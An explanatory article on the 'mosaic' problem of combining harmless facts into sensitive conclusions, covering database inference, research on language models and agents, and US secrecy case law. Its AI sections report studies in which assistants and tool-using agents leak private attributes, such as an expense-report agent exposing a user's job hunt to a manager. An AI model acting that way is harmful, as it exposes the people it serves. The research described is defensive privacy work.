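# How Step-by-Step AI Reasoning Combines Harmless Facts into Sensitive Conclusions

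## How harmless facts add up to a sensitive conclusion

Several pieces of information can together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. A job, a home town and a breed of dog may be enough to identify an anonymous blogger, even though thousands of people share each one. US intelligence officials have long withheld unclassified papers from the public on the grounds that harmless items may need protection because of what they reveal together, an argument known as the mosaic theory. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they publish census tables, as do engineers when they decide which users of a database may see which columns. Language models can now combine facts in this way too, and much of the recent research is about them.

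### The basic terms

A protected conclusion is a fact that someone has a recognised interest in keeping from others, such as a state secret, a diagnosis or the name behind a pseudonym. Aggregation means collecting separate pieces of information in one place. Inference means deriving a fact that isn't stated in any of the pieces. Either can happen without the other. A librarian who files ten thousand press cuttings in one cabinet has aggregated them but may have inferred nothing. A doctor who notices a tremor across a dinner table infers a lot from one observation, without aggregating anything.

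*NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, distinguishes between direct disclosure, in which a system reveals a secret itself, and inference, in which someone works the secret out from open facts. Inference usually leaves some doubt. Sometimes the open facts strictly prove the secret, but more often the proof needs an extra assumption, or the facts only raise the secret's probability above the level its owner can accept.

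Inference is hard to prevent largely because of auxiliary knowledge, which is whatever the person drawing the inference already knows from other sources. Many early database researchers assumed that an attacker reasons only from what the database holds. Ashby and colleagues object that a real adversary also uses common sense and knowledge of the field. In its 2023 guidance on releasing government data, the US standards agency NIST gives the example of a file of medical test results that omits names and patient numbers but keeps the room and time of each visit. The file looks anonymous, but someone with a second list of rooms, times and names could match the results to patients. Since nobody can know whether such a list exists, NIST recommends avoiding the word "anonymization".

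### Sensitive collections and hidden facts

A collection of facts can be sensitive even when no single fact in it is. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is secret as a whole although every entry is unclassified. The same can be true of a log of network faults. An attacker learns almost nothing from one broken circuit, but may learn from a full list of them that the whole network temporarily depends on a single line.

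In other cases, a hidden fact follows from a few open ones. An employer may be willing to disclose its staff list and the salaries it pays, but not which salary belongs to whom. The number of disclosed facts matters little, because two may be enough to work out the hidden one, and even a million would not be enough if they were the wrong ones.

The telephone book is the harder of these cases because it is unclear what the secret is. It might be the agency's total headcount, the strength of a particular unit or the identity of certain employees. Ashby and colleagues insist on deciding this before writing a rule, since otherwise nobody can say how many pages are safe to release. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994), in *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, likewise argued that it should be possible to specify which secrets in a database need protection. Once the secret is specified, the telephone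 book becomes more like the salary list, because certain entries support a particular conclusion.

Ashby and colleagues report that some researchers regarded rules based on quantity alone as "fundamentally unsound". Agencies still adopt such rules because an organisation that treated every telephone number as secret could hardly do business with outsiders.

### A worked example

A hypothetical anonymous writer lives in a city of 2,000,000 adults. Over some months, the writer mentions four facts in passing: they are a nurse, work night shifts, have a pet greyhound and grew up in Wales. Each fact alone fits at least 10,000 people. The table shows what happens as a reader combines them.

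| Fact | Share of adults | Adults who fit this fact alone | Adults left as the facts accumulate | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 6.6 |
| Works nights | 1 in 5 | 400,000 | 4,000 | 2.3 |
| Keeps a greyhound | 1 in 200 | 10,000 | 20 | 7.6 |
| Grew up in Wales | 1 in 20 | 100,000 | 1 | 4.3 |

The last column shows the same calculation in bits, a measure that EFF, a digital-rights group, explains in a primer on identifying facts. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a fact that is true of a share *p* of the population provides −log₂ *p* bits. Multiplying the shares is therefore equivalent to adding the bits. The four facts total about 20.9 bits, which is in theory just enough to pick one adult out of 2,000,000, since log₂ 2,000,000 is also about 20.9.

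The figure of one person is an average, though. The writer certainly fits the description, and on average one of the other 1,999,999 adults will fit it too, so the chance that the writer is the only match is about 37%. A fifth fact that is true of half the city, such as a birthday before July, would raise that chance to about 61%. The reader would still need other information to find the writer's name, such as a captioned photograph from a greyhound club. A colleague on the same ward might recognize the writer from the description alone.

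The sum also assumes that the facts are independent, although nurses are surely more likely than other people to work nights. If half of all nurses work nights, learning that someone works nights adds only 1 bit instead of 2.3 for a reader who already knows the person is a nurse, and the four facts leave 2.5 people. EFF's primer gives an extreme example, in which learning someone's star sign adds nothing because their birthday already determines it.

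Correlation can also make the writer easier to identify. If the original shares hold but only 1 in 1,000 night-shift nurses keeps a greyhound, the dog provides about 10 bits of information, and the expected number of other people who fit drops from 1 to 0.2. Either way, the correct method is to measure how rare each new fact is among the people who fit all the earlier ones.

Data on real populations roughly support the method. *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* calculates that a US postal code, sex and date of birth together carry 29.7 bits and that singling out one US resident takes fewer than 29, so the combination should identify everybody. But Latanya Sweeney found, using 1990 census data, that it identifies 87% of Americans. A likely reason for the shortfall is that postal codes vary so much in population. EFF counted 21,733 residents in one Beverly Hills code and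 452 in one in Louisville, so a postal code reveals far more about some people than about others. A note on the website Low Entropy argues against basing a privacy analysis on entropy (the average number of bits) or any other single statistic.

### Language models and how to score their guesses

A large language model is an AI model trained on a large amount of text to perform language tasks. The user supplies a prompt, and the model generates a reply. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Breaking a task up in this way can improve accuracy, according to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A reasoning model writes these steps by default. Given the nurse's blog, it might write what it infers from the shifts, then what it infers from the dog, and then propose an answer. Models can also draw inferences internally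 without writing any steps, which is called latent reasoning. An agent is a system that can also take actions, such as searching the web, creating files or passing work to other agents, with little human oversight.

Precision and recall measure how well such a system guesses. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right, and recall is the share of all true matches that it finds. Suppose that 500 anonymous writers also have accounts under their own names, and that a program proposes names for 200 of them and gets 180 right. Its precision is 90% and its recall is 36%. Accepting only the guesses with the strongest evidence often raises precision but lowers recall, so either figure alone can mislead. Low recall doesn't reduce the harm to the 180 writers who were correctly identified. The 20 wrong guesses cause a different harm, because each attributes a stranger's writing to a named person.

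### Where the pieces meet

In the simplest case, all the harmless facts are in a single prompt. If somebody pastes in a year of the nurse's posts, the model only has to add its own general knowledge to reach the sensitive conclusion. A single reply can also give its reader enough facts to infer something sensitive. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had AI assistants answer routine messages on behalf of invented users whose stored records pointed to a sensitive attribute, such as diabetes. If an assistant asks for a hotel fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the travel coordinator can infer that the user has diabetes even though the assistant never mentioned it.

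Huang and colleagues sampled five replies per case. Three current models, told to protect privacy, named the sensitive attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. A second model then read the incoming message and each reply, and made three guesses at the attribute. At least one reply led it to the right answer in 16 to 25% of cases, after subtracting the rate for users with nothing sensitive on record.

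The facts may instead be spread across a series of outputs. NIST warns that many data releases can together leak a significant amount of information even when each leaks little, and the same can happen with a model's successive answers or an agent's web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company called Lee's Market. An agent with access to the company's private files searches the web twice for its online traffic growth in 2020. The agent's next search is on another subject but contains the figure 15%. Anyone who can see the queries, such as the search provider, may conclude that traffic grew by 15%.

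An agent that consults several tools can itself combine the harmless facts they return. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu et al., 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. The bank statement has a restaurant charge, the calendar has a matching lunch, the contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. The assistant combines these facts and mentions the user's possible job hunt in a report that goes to the user's manager, although nobody attacked the system or asked it to look for private information.

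Qiao and colleagues define such a case by two conditions on a sensitive conclusion *S*. No single tool result, read alongside the user's instruction, supports *S*, but some set of two or more results does. "Supports" means that *S* passes a fixed procedure of judging and auditing with high confidence, which is a weaker standard than logical proof.

Several agents can also hold one piece each. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, imagine one agent that can look up customers' names, another with their purchases and a third with insurance claims. A questioner who queries all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no heart condition on file, and infers that he is worried about his heart. This is compositional leakage, meaning disclosure that arises only when several outputs are combined. Patil and colleagues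 model the secret as a function of the questioner's initial auxiliary knowledge and the history of questions and answers. The inference about John is less certain than the sum about the nurse, because he may have bought the items for his mother.

Finally, the harmless facts may already be together in the training data before anyone asks the model a question. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various named ones. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use that fact in other tasks, without any chain of thought. Presumably it used what it had learned earlier about where the named cities are. The result suggests that developers may fail to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model if they only delete the documents that state it.

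### What people disagree about

Few people dispute that facts combine in this way. There is more disagreement about whether the combination should be protected when anyone may see each part. A rule applied only to individual facts would allow someone to release the whole telephone book one entry at a time. But almost any fact could belong to some revealing combination, so a rule strict enough to prevent them all would leave very little to publish.

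People also disagree about whether reasoning models change the problem or only reduce the work of combining facts. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained why his company, the AI developer Anthropic, would not let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance. He wrote that powerful AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale. This is mostly a claim about scale, since a patient detective could always have assembled such a picture of one person. Whether a model that reasons in steps also reaches conclusions the detective would have missed is a separate question.

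A per-output filter checks each answer alone, so sensitive information can escape it over many answers, and information theory offers ways to measure how much. In the Lee's Market example, such a filter could easily have passed every query. A history-aware defence checks each answer together with earlier ones, so it might have caught the query containing the figure. But its designers have to separate harmful combinations from useful ones, such as a match between two records that exposes a redundant insurance claim, and they cannot see what the questioner already knows.

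## The secrecy case for protecting combinations of unclassified facts

Intelligence agencies have a particular reason to worry that harmless facts can be combined to reveal secrets, because their own analysts do this work. An analyst studying a foreign army seldom gets to read its war plan, and more often works from facts like a railway timetable and an order for winter boots. An agency that learns secrets this way has to assume that its rivals do the same.

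### The argument as the agencies make it

In the Department of Justice's 1984 *Brief for the Respondents*, government lawyers argued on behalf of the CIA that the readers who matter most are hostile intelligence services, which can collect anything in the public domain and are practised at deducing who a source is from details that look unimportant. They concluded that the CIA must delete from a document both an informant's name and any detail that would lead such a reader to it.

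Whether a reader can recognise those details depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose a foreign service has worked out that one of 300 chemists once did research for the CIA. If an old invoice shows that the money for that research went to a university where three of them taught, the list shrinks to three names. A judge who has never heard of the list sees only an old invoice. The CIA knows the chemist's name and may have some idea of what the foreign service knows, so it is better placed than the judge to see what the invoice would reveal.

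Agencies also have trouble explaining such a danger in public. To show why the invoice matters, the CIA would have to admit that the right name is on the list. Courts have therefore often accepted general explanations or read the details in private. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, cites *Halperin v. CIA*, a 1980 ruling that an agency's account of harm to national security will always be speculative to some extent.

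Refusing to answer can also reveal a secret. If the CIA truthfully told most people that it had no file on them but refused to answer the rest, those it refused could guess that they had files. In *Bassiouni v. CIA* (2004), another case in the guide, a federal appeals court concluded that when a pattern of answers reveals a secret, the agency has to "maintain silence uniformly". The CIA then withholds many harmless answers to protect a few sensitive ones.

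Wrongly releasing a document is also a more serious mistake than wrongly withholding one, because the release can't be undone once a foreign intelligence service has read the document. A historian who is refused a document can ask again in ten years. In *Miller v. Department of Justice* (2008), the court noted that people exposed as American sources may face anything from economic reprisals to death.

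### Three court cases

Later judges repeatedly quoted a passage from *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a decision by the Fourth Circuit, one of the federal appeals courts just below the Supreme Court. Victor Marchetti had worked at the CIA for nearly fourteen years and had promised when he joined not to disclose classified information without permission. After resigning, he published a novel about a fictional spy agency and then planned a book about the CIA. The judges had to decide whether the government could enforce his promise by requiring him to submit his writing to the CIA before publication.

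In United States v. Marchetti, the appeals court held that the CIA could review a former officer's writing before publication, but only to remove classified information that was not already public. Marchetti had signed a secrecy oath when he left the agency, and the judges said they would not enforce it against unclassified information because that would violate his right to free speech.

The famous passage is about whether judges should review the CIA's decisions on what to classify. Chief Judge Haynsworth thought they should not. The significance of one item may depend on many others, he wrote, and "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view of the scene. He was giving judges a reason to defer to the CIA about classified facts, and the same ruling left Marchetti free to publish unclassified ones. Judge Craven agreed with the result but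 not with the deference. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable but let a challenger try to prove otherwise.

Later events give some support to Craven. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government first ordered 339 deletions from Marchetti's book, and the CIA cut its request to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers. Either the agency had overestimated the danger of about half the passages, or it decided to accept the risk.

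The mosaic metaphor itself entered case law with the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had collected their international calls and cables without warrants. The NSA's MINARET programme had searched intercepted messages for names on other agencies' watchlists, which included about 1,200 Americans over the years. Its SHAMROCK programme had processed telegrams entering and leaving the United States, with the help of three telecommunications companies. The court had to decide whether the NSA must say if it had acquired the plaintiffs' messages.

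Judge Robb called naive the plaintiffs' view that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about methods. Suppose five plaintiffs had been in touch with the same North Vietnamese delegation in Paris, three by cable and two by telephone. If the NSA admitted intercepting the first three and denied intercepting the other two, the delegation would learn that its cables were unsafe and its telephone probably safe. The answers would also suggest whom the agencies were interested in. Robb wrote that modern intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work, and quoted the passage from *Marchetti*.

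The court held that the NSA could refuse to answer under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit. The court needed to find only a reasonable danger of exposing a secret, and it owed the government's judgement "utmost deference". Without the answer, the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had intercepted their messages.

Judge Bazelon, joined by Chief Judge Wright, wanted the full court to rehear the case. Congressional hearings had already described SHAMROCK at length, and in another lawsuit the government had admitted acquiring six of a man's messages. Bazelon had read the NSA's secret affidavits and still doubted that one more admission would matter. The trial judge, who had also heard secret testimony from the agency's deputy director, had ordered the agency to answer about SHAMROCK. But Robb's panel read the secret material too and found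 that it strengthened the government's claim. Several judges had read the same secret evidence and still disagreed about what one more fact would add, which counts against the idea that people disagree about mosaics only because some lack the full picture.

The last of the three cases, the Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985), protected a harmless fact only because of what it might lead to. Between 1953 and 1966 the CIA funded MKULTRA, a programme that studied ways of controlling human behaviour. In some experiments researchers gave people drugs such as LSD without their knowledge, and at least two people died. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part. When John Sims and Sidney Wolfe requested the names of the institutions and researchers under FOIA, the CIA released the names of the 59 institutions that had agreed to be named. It withheld the names of the other 21 institutions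 and all the researchers.

A lower court had protected researchers only if the CIA needed to promise secrecy to get the kind of information they supplied. The Court rejected that limit and held that all the MKULTRA researchers were "intelligence sources", whose names the CIA could withhold. It held that the CIA could also withhold the names of their institutions, because someone who knew about the project might deduce a researcher's identity from the name of the university. The Department of Justice had pointed out in its brief that Sims and Wolfe themselves said they wanted the institutions' names in order to find the researchers.

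The Court relied less on classification than on a 1947 statute that made the CIA's director responsible for protecting sources and methods. The CIA had declassified the information years earlier, according to a Department of Justice summary of the ruling. *Sims* is therefore much better authority than *Marchetti* for withholding unclassified facts because of what they reveal together.

The CIA's decision to name 59 institutions is harder to explain, since a reader could presumably deduce a researcher's identity from one of them about as easily as from one of the 21 it withheld. The difference was that the 59 had consented, though the CIA had apparently not asked the individual researchers. The government's lawyers replied that a director may accept a risk when disclosure serves the country, as President Kennedy did when he revealed intelligence about Soviet missiles in Cuba. They added that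 if one release bound the agency to make similar ones, directors would release less. This is a fair answer, but it makes the decision partly one of policy, where the CIA's skill at spotting inferences matters less.

The *Sims* opinion quotes the "trivial to the uninformed" passage, by way of *Halkin*, as a reason to withhold the names of universities. Thirteen years earlier, the passage had explained why judges should not second-guess the classification of secrets. After *Sims*, courts used it to let the government withhold the names of people detained after the September 11 attacks. The legal scholar David Pozen has argued that such claims are almost impossible to check.

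### Classification by compilation

Officials can also classify a whole collection of unclassified facts. President Obama's Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, sets out what they may classify and how. According to the Department of Justice guide, which covers the law to November 2022, the Trump and Biden administrations kept the order in force. Presidents change these rules fairly often, and the guide lists nine earlier versions going back to 1951.

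Under section 1.7(e), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that the individual items do not reveal and that meets the order's usual standards for classification. Those standards impose several further conditions.

Take an invented army base, Fort Alder, and four unclassified documents:

- The canteen's contract says that it will serve 600 fewer people from 1 March.
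- The staff newsletter congratulates an engineering battalion on finishing a course in building on frozen ground.
- A public tender asks for air freight to a small airfield in a northern allied country in the last week of February.
- A job advertisement seeks interpreters in that country's language for six months from March.

Someone who reads all four may conclude that about 600 engineers will spend six months at the airfield. If the deployment is secret, an official would apply the test as follows.

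| What the order requires | How the Fort Alder file meets it |
| --- | --- |
| The compilation reveals an additional association or relationship | It connects the battalion with a place and a date |
| No individual item reveals it | The newsletter gives no destination, and the tender does not mention the battalion |
| An official with classification authority makes the decision | The army refers the file to such an official |
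| The government owns, produced or controls the information | The army produced all four documents |
| The subject is in one of the order's eight categories | Military plans and operations are in the first |
| The official can identify or describe damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause | An enemy could prepare an attack before the engineers have built any defences |

Small changes to the example would make the file ineligible for classification. If the newsletter had named the airfield, the compilation would add little, and the mistake would be in the newsletter. A file of six hundred canteen menus would be much thicker but would reveal no connection between facts. Section 1.7(e) therefore does not support rules based on quantity alone, and an agency that wants to classify its telephone book under it has to say what the book reveals, much as Ashby and colleagues recommended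 for databases. If the army wanted to hide the file only because the deployment had gone over budget, a different part of the order would forbid it, since officials may not classify information to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. They also may not classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need.

Courts have generally been receptive to this argument. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), the D.C. Circuit upheld the classification of compiled information about combat units. A district judge wrote in *Billington v. Department of Justice* (1998) that the "aggregate result does not have to be self-evident", so an agency can succeed even if the judge would not have recognized unaided what the combined facts reveal. But in 1987 the Third Circuit sent back a case about a fortnightly list of military research reports because the agency's account contained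 inconsistencies, even though the court accepted the theory.

Section 1.7(e) is about items that are all held by the government. The guide treats the mosaic theory as a related idea that applies when someone could combine a government record with information that is already public. In *Brennan Center for Justice v. Department of State* (2017), the department had withheld the names of some countries from an alphabetical list. It argued that an expert in American diplomacy could predict which country belonged in a gap in the list. The judge accepted this argument, although the expert would be relying on their own knowledge and not on any document.

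Classifying the Fort Alder file would stop officials from releasing it, but the four documents it draws on would still be on four public websites, where a patient reader could combine them. To prevent that, the army would have to withhold at least one of the documents, and so treat an ordinary tender or job advertisement as a secret.

### Operation Mosaic

The FBI once tested whether people could do this kind of assembly with its own records. Its director, William Webster, described the test, called Operation Mosaic, in a 1982 article. Judge Williams recounted it in the D.C. Circuit's 2019 decision in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, and the complaint in the same lawsuit, *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2016), quotes the article at more length. FBI staff reviewed records that the bureau had released under FOIA after removing everything they thought was sensitive. They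 found that a reader could combine "seemingly innocuous information" with another release or personal knowledge, and that the result could contain clues to an informant's identity or the extent of an investigation. Webster thought the effect was perhaps greatest in the bureau's work on organised crime and foreign spies.

The test addressed a good question, since it used real records that reviewers had passed as safe. But the published account does not include a sample size, a success rate or an example, and it does not explain how much the testers already knew. Someone who knows an informant's name will notice clues to it that would mean nothing to a stranger. A sounder test would have given the records to people who did not know the names, and counted their wrong guesses as well as their right ones. Webster also claimed only that the records could reveal clues, not that the clues were enough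 to identify anyone.

Later researchers have been unable to fill the gaps. In *Operation Mosaic*, Gradecki (2016) asked the FBI for its records of the test and wrote that none of the results had ever become public. The FBI replied that it had no matching documents. Ryan Shapiro, a historian of national security, got the same answer and sued. His complaint alleges that the operation was partly a public relations effort to win limits on FOIA, though he had no internal records to prove it.

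An FBI search for the term "mosaic study" then turned out to have produced a list of 28 files marked relevant or possibly relevant. The bureau said that on closer inspection the files were either irrelevant or had been legally destroyed. The D.C. Circuit found this explanation inadequate and sent the case back for a better one, without considering whether the test had been any good.

In an earlier lawsuit by Shapiro and others, Judge Randolph Moss held that the mosaic theory could cover the FBI's records of how it searched for and processed other records. The FBI could withhold these search lists and processing notes, case by case, where a skilled requester could combine them to expose protected information. Lawfare, a site about national security law, reported on the ruling in March 2017.

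### Secrets assembled outside the government

Two episodes from outside the agencies are better evidence that people can work out secrets by combining unclassified facts. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had read widely, toured weapons plants and interviewed people in the industry, and he said he had used nothing classified.

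In *United States v. Progressive*, the government sued to stop publication of the article. It relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which it read as covering information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produced it. Section 1.7(e) is much narrower and would not cover an article that the government neither owned nor controlled. One of the government's arguments was that nobody had yet published the ideas together, even if each was already public. Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide.

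The ban lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article, so no appeals court ruled on the argument about combination. The episode supports the agencies' claim that an outsider with no access to secrets can get close to one. It also shows how little a court order can do when the pieces are public, since silencing Morland did not stop Hansen. The lawsuit itself suggested to readers that Morland had found something important.

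Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, used public sources for his dissertation to map the fibre-optic cables that carry American communications and match them to the businesses that depended on them. The map showed where damage to a few cables would do the most economic harm. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2003 that the map had alarmed officials and executives. Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's adviser on cybersecurity, suggested that Gorman hand in the dissertation, get his grade and then burn it. Gorman and his supervisors decided to publish only general findings.

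The location of any one cable was not much of a secret. The pattern was sensitive, and Gorman had found it through analysis, not by obtaining a document that should have been secret. His work supports the agencies' claim that outsiders can combine harmless facts into something dangerous. But if a graduate student can see the pattern before the government does, it weakens their claim that only the agency knows which facts matter.

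### Language models as the adversary's analysts

Both Morland and Gorman needed months of skilled work. In *AI and Declassification* (2024), Adam Klein, a former chairman of the US government's privacy oversight board, argued that language models could help foreign intelligence services do such work better and on a much larger scale. He was mainly concerned with redacted documents, in which officials have blacked out the secret parts. Language models learn to predict text from its context, and a redacted document still contains the context around the missing text.

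Klein expected an analyst using a model to have two advantages over one working alone. First, the model could help detect patterns. Officials may have unconscious habits in how they describe or redact a certain programme, and a model trained on enough documents might connect a dull adjective or a type of citation with a particular technology. Second, the model would save labour. Russia and China have a limited number of analysts who know the American government well, and with a model's help they could get through far more documents. Klein thought this could work even if most guesses were wrong, because analysts could throw out the bad ones and investigate the rest.

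In this last step, an analyst can discard guesses that conflict with known facts, but can't tell a plausible wrong guess from a right one without something to check it against. Klein says adversaries have plenty of material for checking guesses, including stolen and leaked documents and sometimes both redacted and complete versions of the same text. These would let them train a model and measure how often its guesses are right. The length of a black box also limits what can be underneath it.

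On this argument, a release that was harmless in 2024 may not stay harmless, even if nobody publishes anything more on the subject. An adversary can also keep the document and analyze it again with every new model, while officials have to decide whether it is safe before those models exist.

A more recent thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at the US immigration enforcement agency ICE, applies the argument to FOIA. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks* summarises the thesis for a homeland security news site. Under the law, someone could make many requests over a long period without having to explain why. Simmons argues that AI could then combine the results and reconstruct sensitive details of law enforcement, such as operational patterns. Congress wrote the law for paper files, which were much harder to search and compare in bulk.

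Neither work establishes how large the danger is. Klein offers a mechanism and some examples of redacted pages, but no experiment in which a model recovered a secret, and Seldon reports no such experiment by Simmons. Neither identifies a court or agency that has withheld a record because of what an AI model might combine it with. Models have improved a great deal since Klein wrote, which makes his prediction more plausible but doesn't show how many secrets they can recover from real government releases.

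Klein opposed a sharp cut in disclosure because he thought the agencies would lose too much public trust. For new documents, he suggested a Canadian practice in which officials replace the secret words with a general description in square brackets, so readers can't use the length of a gap to guess the words. The drawback is that the public no longer sees the original page.

Both authors also want agencies to use AI on their own records before release. The State Department has already used models trained on its reviewers' past decisions to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables. But a model that imitates past reviewers will also repeat their oversights, and Operation Mosaic was about records that reviewers had passed. Klein proposes something closer to a mock attack, in which an agency's own experts try to infer the hidden text from everything an adversary is likely to have. The experts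 could include every earlier release, which no human reviewer can remember. They would still have to guess at what foreign services have stolen and what a requester knows privately. Webster had complained in 1982 that his staff had no way of knowing what requesters knew.

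## The objection that almost any fact could be part of a mosaic

If officials can't know everything a reader already has, they can't rule out that a given document will supply the last missing piece. Agencies treat this as a reason for caution, but critics think it is the main weakness of the mosaic theory, because it is true of every document the government holds. Even a post office's opening hours could help a foreign intelligence service that knew an American agent collected letters there after work.

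### Pozen and Jaffer

David Pozen was a second-year law student when the Yale Law Journal published his study, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, in December 2005. He objects to how agencies and courts have used the theory, though he calls the theory itself "essentially valid" in the abstract, which appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*.

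According to Pozen's history, the doctrine changed little for years and few people had heard of it. After the September 11 attacks, agencies asserted it more aggressively, which tested how far judges would defer to them. In a 2005 radio interview with WNYC Studios, Pozen agreed that requesters had defeated a mosaic claim under FOIA only once. He added that the government wins most national security cases, so its record doesn't prove that the mosaic argument was decisive.

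The exception was *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*. A reporter had asked for summary figures on the FBI's use of its power to search property without immediately telling the target. The government argued that adversaries who knew the pattern of use could adapt to it. The court did its own analysis of the figures, found the argument too weak and ordered the government to release them. Pozen thought other courts could use the case as a template.

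Pozen describes many mosaic claims as "unfalsifiable", meaning that no evidence could count against them. An agency says that an unknown adversary might use a document in an unpredictable way. If years pass without harm, the agency can say that the adversary may still be looking for the last piece. If a judge can't see how the document would help anyone, the agency can reply that it only seems trivial to the uninformed. This leaves a requester with almost nothing to rebut, and Pozen worried that agencies would use the argument when they knew their case for secrecy was weak.

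His fairly modest remedy is for courts to examine mosaic claims more closely than they have, reject unrealistic ones, and still defer to plausible ones. People constantly draw new conclusions by combining pieces of information, so he considers every FOIA case "at heart, a 'mosaic' case". On this view, an agency shouldn't get extra deference for using the metaphor.

In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) distinguishes between the mosaic as a description of how facts combine and the mosaic as an argument. Hardly anyone disputes the description. The controversy starts when the government uses the mosaic to justify withholding records, silencing citizens or collecting information that people would otherwise keep private. Government lawyers can cite Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb as proof that the description is true, but a critic can agree and still ask why a particular document should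 be secret.

### The argument in steps

The critics' case takes the agencies' own premise and derives a conclusion that nobody accepts:

1. For almost any document, there is some set of other facts that would combine with it to reveal something harmful.
2. An agency may withhold a document whenever such a set of facts exists.
3. Therefore, an agency may withhold almost any document.

FOIA makes disclosure the rule and secrecy the exception, so the conclusion must be wrong. The premise about combinations is hard to deny, so the faulty premise is the rule that a possible combination is enough to justify secrecy. That rule doesn't distinguish one document from another. A reason that applies equally to the post office's opening hours and to a list of informants can't explain why the list should be secret.

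This argument doesn't defeat every mosaic claim. It does mean that an agency has to explain what is special about the document, by answering four questions:

- **What is the picture?** The agency should identify the protected conclusion that a reader might reach.
- **Which pieces are missing?** If a reader would still need ten other secrets after seeing the document, withholding it achieves little.
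- **Who holds the other pieces?** The agency should have some reason to think that a particular adversary has them or could get them.
- **What does this document add?** The adversary should be noticeably closer to the conclusion with the document than without it.

In the earlier example of the 300 chemists, the CIA could answer all four questions about the invoice. The picture is one chemist's name, the missing piece is the university, and a foreign service holds the list of 300. The invoice cuts that list to three, so it adds log₂(300/3), or about 6.6 bits of information. In the post office example, an agency could describe a possible picture but would usually have no reason to think that anyone knew about the letters.

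An agency doesn't need to be certain that releasing a record would cause harm. FOIA's exemption for law enforcement records, for example, applies when release "could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings". But that standard requires more than a possibility of interference, and much of the disagreement in court has been about when a possibility becomes a reasonable expectation.

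### The names of the detained

The US government had detained 1,182 people in its investigation of the September 11 attacks by early November 2001, when it last published a count. Several public interest groups filed FOIA requests for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of their arrest, detention and release. The groups cited press reports that officials had mistreated detainees and denied some of them lawyers. A district judge ordered the government to release the names. She held that the mosaic theory could justify withholding classified information but not a blanket refusal to release law enforcement records.

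A D.C. Circuit panel reversed that order 2–1 in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003). Judge Sentelle's majority opinion held that a complete list would give terrorists a "composite picture" of the investigation. A terrorist group would generally know where its members had been around September 11. It could compare that with the list to work out where investigators had concentrated and which members they had missed. It might also discover that the government had briefly held a member, released him and kept watching him. Sentelle thought judges were in "an extremely poor position to second-guess" officials about such dangers.

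Judge Tatel dissented. He had no doubt that the government could withhold some of the information, but he objected that it had treated all the detainees alike. James Reynolds, the Justice Department official who explained the danger in a sworn declaration, had conceded that some detainees turned out to have "no information useful to the investigation". When the groups sued, the government had charged 108 detainees with federal crimes, one of them over the attacks. Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from the names of people they had never heard of. The majority suggested that some of these people might have attended the same mosque as a suspect, but Tatel replied that Reynolds should have said so under oath if that was the case.

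The government's claim does reasonably well on most of the four questions.

| Question | The government's case for withholding the names |
| --- | --- |
| What is the picture? | Where the investigation was focused and which members of a group it had reached |
| Which pieces are missing? | A complete, official list of the people detained |
| Who holds the other pieces? | Terrorist groups, which know their own members and roughly where they were |
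| What does each name add? | Potentially a lot for a member or associate, but Reynolds gave no clear account for people with no links to terrorism |

Tatel also argued that the list might mislead terrorists. If the government had detained two people in Detroit but questioned a thousand in Chicago, a list of detainees would point to Detroit. The majority assumed that more pieces produce a better picture, but they don't always do so when the missing pieces differ systematically from the ones a reader has.

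The claim about lawyers' names was weaker, because terrorists would first have to work out whom each lawyer represented. The majority expected reporters to contact the lawyers and compile a list of detainees. Tatel answered that professional rules generally forbid lawyers to identify a client without consent, and that detainees were already free to identify themselves. The government had also released a full list of the lawyers for detainees facing federal charges.

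Members of the public combine facts too. An arrest date and a release date together show how long someone was in custody, and a long detention without charge might be unconstitutional. Tatel found no justification in Reynolds's declaration for withholding the release dates. By hiding them, the government made it harder to detect the abuses that the groups were investigating, whether or not it also hindered terrorists.

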